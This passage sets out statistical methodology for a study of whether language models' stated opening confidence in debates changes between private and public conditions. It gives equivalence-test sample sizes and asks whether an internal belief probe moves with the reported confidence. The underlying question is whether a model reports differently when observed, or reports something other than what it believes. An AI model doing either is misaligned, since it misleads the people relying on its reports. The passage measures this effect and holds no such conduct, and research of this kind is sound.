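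Prasad and Nguyen's table gives each model's average opening confidence in private and public debates. The ten differences range from a fall of 8.7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to a rise of 5.8 for GPT-4o mini. They average −0.58, with a standard error of about 1.5 and a 90% interval from −3.3 to +2.2. Assuming that the paper labels its public condition correctly, the debates rule out an average effect of four points but not one of three.

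Using an equivalence test to show that any shift is smaller than three points takes slightly more data than detecting a three-point shift. If the true effect is zero and the standard deviation is 16 points, an 80% chance of showing equivalence requires about 490 independent reports in each condition, or about 100 questions rated in both conditions if the paired ratings have a correlation of 0.8.

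The belief measure needs its own equivalence test. Suppose the reported confidence rises by four points and a probe, converted to the same scale, shows a nonsignificant rise of two points with a 90% interval from −1 to +5. The model's belief could have risen as much as its report, so the researcher couldn't call the change a signal.
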